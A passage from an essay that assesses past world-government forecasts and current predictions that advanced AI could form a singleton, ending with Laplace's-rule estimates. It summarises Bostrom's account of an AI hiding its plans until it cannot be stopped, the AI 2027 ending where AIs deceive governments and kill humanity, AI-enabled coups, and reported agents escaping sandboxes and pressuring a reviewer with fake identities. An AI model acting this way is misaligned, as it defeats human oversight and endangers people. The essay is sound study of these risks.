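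A hidden risk of extinction probably can't bring the total up to Russell's 6%. Given the record, barbarism and world government together account for at most 3.7%, so extinction would have to supply the other 2.3%. But most wars terrible enough to wreck civilisation would presumably leave some people alive. If barbarism were three times as likely as extinction, the total would be at most about 5%.

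### How other long-range forecasts did

In 1967 the American strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by that year. Richard Albright later had eight experts judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

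Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of a hundred innovations. Even if they meant something weaker, they must have thought those innovations more than 83% likely, because they gave odds of up to five to one in favour for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Muehlhauser admits that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that nobody knows how obvious they would have looked to other experts in 1967.

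Forty-five per cent is still far better than the record on world government, but a new technology, such as Wells's aeroplane, does not need the consent of every strong government. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser has the impression that futurists have been much better at judging what will be technically feasible than when it will come or how it will affect society. He has no systematic survey to support this, but it fits Wells very well.

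The spread of nuclear weapons is a closer comparison because it depends on governments. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that they were far too pessimistic and that independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies. Forecasters had listed every country that went on to build a bomb, but also many that never did. Forecasts of arsenals were often just as inflated. In 1957 an American estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but the Soviet Union had four at that point.

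Jonas Schneider's chapter in *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), edited by Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, examines twelve declassified American assessments, written between 1957 and 1991, of how far nuclear weapons would spread. He finds that eight strongly overestimated the number of countries that would seek or acquire the bomb, and three slightly underestimated it. He thinks the analysts knew a good deal about each country's reactors and engineers but little about its leaders' intentions, so they inferred the intentions from the technical capability. The physicists and Herz similarly inferred what governments would do about the bomb from what it could do.

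Tetlock and colleagues had a better design than these retrospective collections, because they put the same questions to a group in advance. In 1988 and 1997 they asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. By 2022 they could score the 25-year answers. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

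On nuclear proliferation, the specialists did better than the others, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. On borders they did no better, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation. Both groups underestimated the probability of border changes, especially over the first five years. The border results are more relevant to world government, since world unification would be the largest border change in history. Nine of the forty border questions ended in a change within 25 years, and none of these changes was a merger.

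Some long-range forecasting is therefore possible, although the study is weak evidence. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that specialists looking 25 years ahead would rank a country that did go nuclear above one that did not 97% of the time. But it suggests that they did this well partly because most of the questions were easy. In 1988, for example, Pakistan was clearly likelier than Sweden to build a bomb.

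### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written about Russell's forecast, thinks such errors have a common source. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argues that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One reason is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that forecasters confuse predicting what will happen with warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

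This fits Russell's first two outcomes well but the forecasts of world government less well, because Szilard and others expected people to act on an enormous scale. They were right that people would respond, but they underestimated smaller measures, such as missiles that were harder to find, a direct line between capitals and a treaty against the spread of the bomb. Each reduced the danger somewhat without requiring a great power to give up its independence.

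Readers of Schubert's essay offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month in the summer of 1914 to prevent a general war and failed, and financial authorities did not prevent the 2008 crash. The peaceful end of the Soviet Union surprised nearly everybody, and one reader denied that it showed people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Another pointed out that settling the matter would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody has.

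Schubert replied with a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, including a disaster that comes too fast and a conflict between the people who would have to prevent it. Both conditions apply to nuclear war. Petrov had minutes to act during the false alarm, and the American and Soviet governments barely trusted each other. So the Cold War was not a clear case for optimism by Schubert's own test, even though it ended well.

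Some predictions of disaster don't come true because people act on them. EUISS lists the fear that computers would crash on 1 January 2000, which prompted technicians to act in time, and the thinning of the ozone layer, which governments halted after agreeing in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible. Schubert adds that a flat prediction of disaster may move people more than a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, which is easy to dismiss because everybody knows that somebody will.

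Warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons probably helped to limit it, but most were still too pessimistic. In 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, told President Johnson that if India and Japan followed China in building a bomb, nobody would be able to stop the spread. Johnson then gave priority to an agreement with the Soviet Union, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits such treaties, along with American promises to defend allies and penalties for governments caught trying to build a bomb, with limiting the number of nuclear states. But Schneider reports that his finding about the intelligence assessments stays the same after he allows for the effect of the warnings.

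A similar defence of Russell covers only part of his forecast. His warnings may have made nuclear war a little less likely, and so helped prevent the extinction or barbarism he predicted. But that would not explain why no world government formed, since he wanted the warnings to bring one about. Nor would it excuse him for leaving out the possibility that the world would only partly heed a warning and survive with its armies intact.

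### Which forecasts people remember

The five failures in the table amount to little more than one observation, because Szilard, Russell and Toynbee were answering nearly the same question about the same half-century. No world government formed, so they were all wrong together, and a hundred more forecasters who agreed with them would have been wrong too. Anyone who thought in 1950 that there would be no world government by 2000 was right, but most such people probably never wrote it down. We therefore can't judge from the table how good the thinkers of the period were in general.

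Selective memory also biases the record of forecasts. A famous philosopher's confident mistake makes a good story, and UnHerd wrote about Russell's in 2021 because Schubert had just posted it on Twitter as an example of a wrong prediction. Taagepera's 1978 remark that a world state was many centuries away has not been revived in the same way. But people also remember forecasters for their successes. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's advice not to pick past thinkers who are famous because they got some big things right, and concludes that the record is not bad enough to justify dismissing long-range forecasts altogether.

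Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by reputation. All of those he could score did badly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers claim he is 86% accurate, got 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. To find anyone better, Luu had to pick people from memory, which he admits brings back the bias. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply, also disagrees with the way Luu evaluates track records.

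### What the better forecasters did differently

The same caution applies to Brodie, Niebuhr and Orwell, who stand out now because they were right about the bomb or about world government. Still, it may have helped that they tended to ask what governments and peoples were likely to do in the new situation, while Russell and Einstein more often asked what humanity needed to do. The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum took much the same approach as the first group in 1983, a year of great alarm. Yusuf quotes his prediction that the nuclear future would "follow a middle path between nuclear war and nuclear disarmament", with the two superpowers continuing to deter each other. The Soviet Union broke up eight years later, but the rest of his prediction has held.

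The record of American intelligence provides some evidence that asking about intentions improves forecasts. In 1958 an internal review found that analysts had too little reporting on the political side of nuclear decisions, and the State Department asked its diplomats to supply more. The analysts then judged correctly in 1960 that West Germany and Sweden had no plans to build a bomb, although both could have. According to Schneider, analysts almost stopped overestimating such Western countries in the 1960s. They continued to overestimate India, where they had few sources on its leaders' intentions.

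In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters about the chance of nuclear war over the next 10 and 25 years. Those who thought deterrence was robust gave lower chances and scored better, but this is a single observation, and one nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. On average, the proliferation specialists put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same figure, 40% and 42%.

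Luu found that the better forecasters he studied knew their subjects in depth and learned from their past errors, while the poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. Herz learned from his error, withdrawing his claim about the territorial state within eleven years and explaining what he had missed. Toynbee changed his mind about how world government would come about, but he still predicted it.

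Forecasters can also improve by pooling their answers. When Tetlock and colleagues averaged a group's forecasts, the average beat most of the group's members, and the gain was largest for 25-year forecasts. Averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones, so an average of Szilard, Burnham, Einstein and Toynbee would still have predicted a world government.

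## How AI is now predicted to produce a singleton

Some forecasters now expect advanced AI to put the world under a single decision-maker, and a few have described in detail how this could happen by about 2030. Most of them build on an argument about superintelligence that Nick Bostrom developed between 2005 and 2014. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most such work at least as well as capable people do.

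### Bostrom's argument

In his 2005 note, Bostrom gave three reasons to expect that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. The first was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. The second was that people might come to want a singleton as problems such as arms races grew worse, especially after a catastrophic war. The third was that somebody might get far enough ahead in AI or nanotechnology to stop everyone else from catching up. Carneiro had relied on the trend and Einstein on the fear of war, so only the third was new.

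Someone can agree with Bostrom's forecast without expecting a singleton this century, because the forecast is only that one will form "eventually". Suppose a singleton forms at a constant hazard rate s, and humanity dies out without one at a constant rate x. The chance that a singleton ever forms is s/(s + x), which is above one half whenever s is larger than x, however small both are. If s is 0.2% a year and x is 0.1%, the chance is two thirds, but the average wait until one or the other happens is more than 300 years.

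In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worked out how AI could produce a decisive lead. He began with the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so the effort grows as the AI gets smarter. If the effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Bostrom thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called the takeoff, would probably be explosive, though he admitted that the farming and industrial revolutions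 had taken centuries or millennia.

AI experts are divided about this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That would be an enormous change, but a much slower one than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days.

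He then compared the length of the takeoff with the leads that countries have held in past technology races. For six weapons and space technologies of the Cold War, the gap between the first country and the second ranged from about one month to 60 months. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will finish before the next one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. As an intermediate case, Bostrom described a project that needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the first project, the first project reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

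Such a lead could give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. The AI could be far better than its opponents at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons research, and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

Whoever has this advantage must also choose to use it, which the United States did not do when it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom thought an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI might value resources without limit. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 might later push out the remaining 25, so each of them has some reason to uphold the existing rules. A single AI doesn't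 have this problem. And if it could disarm every other country without killing anybody, the moral and practical objections would be much weaker than those to a nuclear war.

Bostrom concluded only that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton. He gave no date or probability, and the book's forecast depends mostly on a fast takeoff.

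The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the inference that a fast AI would lead to a dominant project. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter, he wrote that new technologies usually spread, because a small group can earn more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The largest technology companies now spend more than $100 billion a year, so by the same arithmetic they would need only a hundredfold increase. Christiano agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump could be decisive. He also noted that if AI research became the world's most important resource overnight, the value of a company's assets could change so much that its share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01% to 90%.

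### One state or company pulls ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the case for this route most strongly in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, states that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. In his view, a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical superiority over Iraq in 1991. He forecast this advantage but did not predict that the winner would go on to govern everyone else. He also wrote that the United States and its allies must win, but as an appeal rather than a prediction.

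A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a British research organisation, discussed this in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. But if AI and robots make an economy grow faster the larger it gets, the leader pulls away. A simple formula for such growth is

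dY/dt = aY²,

where Y is output and a is a constant. Suppose two economies follow this formula and one is six months behind. The formula gives infinite output at some date, which no real economy can reach. One year before the leader's date, the leader is 1.5 times as large as the follower. Five weeks before, it is about six times as large, and four days before, about fifty times, even though the follower is still only six months behind. In practice shortages of energy and materials would slow the leader at some point, and the follower could gain from trade or buy the same robots. The argument therefore depends on how long growth keeps accelerating before it meets such limits.

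Forethought has also studied how a small group could use AI to seize a single country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who attempt a coup have always needed obedient soldiers and officials, and that AI could do the work of both. They warn about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secretly built-in loyalties, and a few people keeping the most capable systems to themselves, and they propose safeguards against each. A successful coup would not by itself create a singleton, since its leaders would still face other states, but if the country was already dominant, the coup could decide who controls one.

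The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It has two endings, and a singleton forms in both. The story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027 and learns that its best AI has been lying to it. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind.

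In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The President shuts down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five main American competitors and moves most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. By 2028 the committee has a superintelligence that obeys it. China's weaker AI agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space. By 2030 countries are joining a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. This government is closer to Burnham's American empire than to the world federation that the campaigners of 1947 wanted, though it is formally a federation.

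### An AI takes power itself

Bostrom also described how a superintelligence might take control from its makers. It would first improve itself, then prepare in secret while appearing to cooperate, and act openly only when nobody could stop it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter, it might begin this last stage by killing the humans to remove opposition.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* follows this pattern fairly closely. The committee decides not to slow down, and OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, becomes the adviser that every politician and general relies on. It could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but waits, because people could still switch it off. It persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace agreement under which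 both governments will replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but the two systems have built it to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everybody with biological weapons.

In this ending, the singleton forms in 2029 through a treaty between two governments that believe they are keeping their independence. Kokotajlo had suggested something similar years earlier, in the discussion below Katja Grace's summary. One reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as cases in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that smallpox and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local allies too, and might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge itself once the war was over.

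Ira Straus, an advocate of federalism, is surer than any of these writers. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) notes that people have campaigned for a world federation for more than a century without getting closer to one. He thinks an AGI could improve itself quickly enough to set up its own world government, and probably would, to make the world stable and itself secure. He calls this a "practical near-inevitability". He expects the first AGI would act early to prevent others from emerging. Straus thinks it might run a totalitarian nightmare or leave people a great deal of freedom, or possibly both, and he suggests trying to persuade it to tolerate human self-government.

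Straus gives no year, and his argument that AGI will come soon is weak. He writes that whatever is possible becomes inevitable given enough time, and that if AGI is possible it is therefore "inevitably coming soon". The first claim is doubtful, and even if it were true, we could not infer from it when AGI will arrive. The only reason he gives for expecting a single AGI is that the first would probably race ahead.

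Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent countries with a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top of it. They do not predict that AI will produce a singleton.

AI agents have already shown some of the behaviour that this route requires. Garton Ash (2026) recounts in *History of the Present* that OpenAI's agents formed a coordinated "swarm", broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents from Anthropic and Meta also got out of their test environments. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure a human reviewer into approving it. By Garton Ash's account, the agents did these things to achieve goals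 that people had assigned to them, which is very different from wanting to govern people. But he also cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who thinks that agents will seek power because it helps them achieve whatever goals they have.

### States agree to joint control

Governments might also put the most capable AI under common control before any of them could use it against the others. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider merging their countries' research into one international project or setting up an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy in December 2027. Their engineers have worked out how to verify an agreement, but neither government fully trusts the verification or wants to look weak, so they do nothing.

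Both ideas come from existing proposals. Some people have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. In 2025 Forethought published a different model, based on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, so the United States could share the project and still lead it. The United States seems more likely to accept this model than Einstein's plan or Baruch's, but it is less attractive to China for the same reason.

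In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The planners assume that China hides the other 1.5%, and they calculate that it would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with those chips. In the mid-2030s both countries pause development when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

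In their introduction to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox stress that it spreads power widely and keeps the process reversible during this cautious decade. Around 2040, however, the governments hand final control of their nuclear weapons to AIs they have come to trust. People continue to make ordinary policy, but no president or general can start a war if the AIs refuse. If those AIs also acted together, the result would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Alexander writes that Plan A "isn't another prediction". It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, though it tries to portray everyone else realistically.

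Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to agree never to build superintelligence. In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, he argues that they could enforce a ban because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company. States in the agreement would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who broke it. He thinks better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, his ban would leave governments with most of their other powers. He does not predict that they will adopt it.

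Garton Ash doubts that governments will adopt anything of the kind soon. Chatham House, a British research institute, has argued that they will coordinate only after a major crisis, and he thinks even this is too optimistic. After Hiroshima, governments took 25 years to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force, although only a handful of states were building bombs. In AI, several companies are racing each other as well, and a disaster would not hurt every country and company equally.

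American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These steps resemble the teletype link of 1963 more than the Baruch Plan, because neither government offered to give up control of any chip or model. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they quote President Trump as insisting that the United States leads China and "will continue to do so".

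### Which texts predict and which only warn

| Source | Route | Date | Stated confidence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2005 | Any | None | "More likely true than not" | Forecast |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Leading project or its AI | None | More likely after a fast takeoff | Conditional forecast |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One state or alliance | By about 2030 | Treats the advantage as certain | Forecast of the advantage, appeal about who should have it |
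| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | Small group within a state | None | None | Warning |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI, or an American committee | 2029 or 2030 | One of many possible futures | Scenario meant as a forecast |
| Straus, 2025 | AI | "Soon" | Nearly inevitable | Forecast |
| Rendall and colleagues, 2026 | State or AI | None | None | Warning |
| Miotti, 2026 | Agreed ban | None | None | Warning and proposal |
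| Plan A, 2026 | Joint control | 2040 | None | Proposal |

*AI 2027* is the hardest of these to classify. Like Wells's novels, it gives dates and detailed mechanisms, but Wells did not claim that his novels were forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their goal is "predictive accuracy", though they also call the story one of many possible futures. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. If there is no singleton by the end of 2030, the scenario will have been wrong, but the error will discredit them less than if they had called that date certain.

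### Hanson and the spread of innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008, when he debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a sudden takeover by one project is unlikely. He repeated his objections in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 response to Bostrom's book ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability). In his view, intelligence means being good at many different mental tasks, and people get better at those through many small innovations, so no single insight is likely to make one team much better at everything. Teams also sell, license and copy each other's innovations, so a project that relied only on its own would fall behind those that traded with others.

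In a 2000 paper, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years or faster under industry. Another jump of that size could make it double within weeks. But he expects many firms and cities to share in the growth, as they did before. No farming village took over the world, and neither did the first industrial town. Britain, the first industrial country, came to govern about a quarter of the world's people, which suggests that a long lead can bring power and still fall well short of a singleton.

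Today's AI models count somewhat against Hanson's first point, because one general training method has given them many skills at once. How quickly companies copy each other supports his second point. But he was badly wrong about timing. In 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and concluded that human-level AI might be two to four centuries away.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

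Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, making useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, courts and armies have even more reason to be careful, because their mistakes can kill or ruin people.

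Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A clever system can do little without money, machines and permission, and people can decide how much of these to give it. They would therefore rely on audits, limits on access and backup systems, and they expect defenders to use AI as well as attackers. If they are right, no project will suddenly become able to dominate everybody else.

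Other sceptics make a similar point about economic growth. Rendall and colleagues cite some who say that even the most brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production, and then into everyday practice, before they speed up growth.

Their case is weakest for AI research itself, because a company that uses AI to improve its next model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt anything. Governments can also drop their usual caution when they are afraid. In *AI 2027*, both countries suspend ordinary regulations in special economic zones so that AIs can build robots and weapons quickly. The two sides therefore disagree less about how fast AI will improve in a laboratory than about whether that improvement is enough to produce power outside it.

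### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly". That state might locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that other countries' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. Because this would be so dangerous, they expect rivals to stop it, and say they could use anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what goes on inside them.

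The argument extends Brodie's, but it is weaker because the possible loss may be small relative to the gain. An attack on Moscow risked the loss of Washington, which was so great that even a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter. A state that bids for strategic monopoly may be risking some data centres to gain control of the world. If the gain is nine times the loss, Brodie's reasoning implies that rivals need a better than 90% chance of wrecking the project to deter the bid. Unlike retaliation, however, sabotage can end the bid even if the threat of it failed to deter.

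It is uncertain whether an attack by rivals would end a bid to form a singleton. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the fear of them slow the Chinese project by 25% and later 40%, but do not stop it. A missile strike would do more damage, but Bostrom noted in 2014 that a state is more likely to destroy a foreign project if the host country lacks an effective deterrent, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rivals must also find out about a project in time, which may be hard if most of the progress happens in software.

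Some other analysts think a monopoly is unlikely even without sabotage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others believe spying would soon erase any advantage. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike, justified or not, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

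### How long a lead lasts today

Nobody seems to be far ahead now. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson put open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models overall. Four months is near the bottom of Bostrom's range of one to 60 months.

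That figure probably understates the leads that matter, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them use. In April 2026, according to Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. *AI 2027* predicted that the gap between companies' internal models and their public ones would grow once AI began to automate research.

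That automation may have begun. Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of these agents in early 2026, though he co-wrote it and so is not a neutral judge. According to Garton Ash, Silicon Valley experts expect AI to be training its own successors within a couple of years.

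These are judgments rather than measurements. Writing code is also only part of research, and a company whose AI writes all its code may still need people to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### Why a short lead today does not settle the question

A one-month lead sounds small at the current pace of AI research, but it would represent more progress if research sped up. The next table uses three speeds from *AI 2027*, ranging from 4 times the normal pace, when AI codes better than any person, to 250 times, when AI is a superintelligent researcher.

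| Speed of AI research | Progress in a one-month lead, at the normal pace | Progress in a four-month lead, at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 times | 4 months | 16 months |
| 25 times | 2 years | 8 years |
| 250 times | 21 years | 83 years |

This arithmetic assumes that the lead stays the same length in calendar time, but it could shrink or grow. Rivals who steal or copy the leader's model would close the gap at once. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model early in 2027, and OpenBrain later loses its lead by slowing down for safety. A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold both sides to a similar pace. The lead could grow because the first developer with an AI that speeds up research will benefit from it before rivals do, and may stop publishing or selling its best work. Decades of progress in AI also don't amount to decades of progress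 in weapons, because people still have to build and test the weapons.

Today's short leads are therefore good evidence that nobody is dominant now, and some evidence that ideas spread quickly between companies. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if research ran many times faster, because no company has yet been through such a period.

A close race might not prevent a singleton. In the AI Futures Project's variation on *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, this version also ends with an "Earth-ruling superintelligence", called Consensus-1. It enforces a treaty among the competing AIs that limits one of them to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%.

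## What the failed forecasts imply for the AI predictions

Nobody has ever lived under a world government. One way to estimate the chance of one forming, without weighing any arguments about AI, is to count the years that have passed without one. The usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, an event that has not happened in N years has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening in the next year. The formula follows from assuming that the event has the same unknown chance every year and that, before any years have passed, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

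### Counting years

For a period of 25 years, we multiply the chances of getting through each year without a world government. After T years without one, the product is

(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + 25)/(T + 26).

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (T + 1)/(T + 26). The chance of a first world government within 25 years is therefore 25/(T + 26). The result depends heavily on when the count starts:

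| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Years without a world government | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3000 BC | Early states | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 1901 | Wells's *Anticipations* | 125 | 17% |
| 1945 | The atomic bomb | 81 | 23% |
| 2022 | The release of ChatGPT | 4 | 83% |

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends starting the count of years when the event becomes much more likely. For example, the years before a building existed shouldn't count as years in which it didn't collapse. By this standard 3000 BC is too early, because for most of the time since then no ruler could have sent an order around the world. But starting in 1945 assumes that the bomb made world government much more likely, as Einstein and Burnham believed, and starting in 2022 assumes that AI has done so, which is what people disagree about.

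The essay suggests averaging over several dates if none stands out. The first three rows average 13%, and adding the fourth raises the average to 31%. So we can't use the rule to settle the argument about AI, because we have to take a side before we can choose which rows to average.

The unit of time can also change the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, while the other treats it as ten trials and gets 52%. Under their corrected formula, the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T), whatever the unit. Counting from 1945, this gives a 24% chance of world government within 25 years, so the choice of unit makes little difference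 here.

A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives any new event a 50% chance in its first year. Someone who applied it in 1945 would have put the chance of a world government by 1970 at 96%, which is far too high. The LessWrong essay proposes replacing 1/(N + 2) with 1/(N + M + 2), and choosing M to make the first year's chance reasonable. If we put the chance for the first year after the war at 1 in 200, M is 198, and the estimate for the next 25 years falls from 23% to 8%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, it falls to 2%.

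*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a similar method to forecast AGI. The forecaster has to choose the chance of success on the first trial, how quickly to lower that estimate as failures accumulate, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. These choices are still judgments, but other people can see them and object. For someone who sets AI aside, a few per cent seems a more sensible starting point than 23%.

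### Counting technologies

We could also count technologies. At least four times in the twentieth century, writers argued that new technology had made a world of separate states untenable. Wells said this about railways, steamships and telegraphs, and interwar writers said much the same about aircraft. Einstein and others then said it about the atomic bomb, and Russell about hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. None of these technologies produced a world government. If AI is the fifth case, Laplace's rule gives it a 1/(4 + 2) chance, or about 17%, of producing one.

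This is the chance that AI *ever* leads to a world government, so we can't compare it directly with the 25-year figures. The four cases are also far from independent. Wells was involved in the first two and Russell in the last two, and the same few governments refused to unite each time. If we count aircraft as part of transport and missiles as part of the bomb, only two failures remain and the chance rises to 1 in 4.

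Weaker evidence of failure makes AI look more likely to succeed because the rule starts at 50%, and weaker evidence lowers that figure less. Someone who began at 1 in 20 would be at 1 in 24 after four failures. The count of failures should therefore worry people who are nearly certain that AI will unite the world, but it hardly affects anyone who already thought this unlikely.

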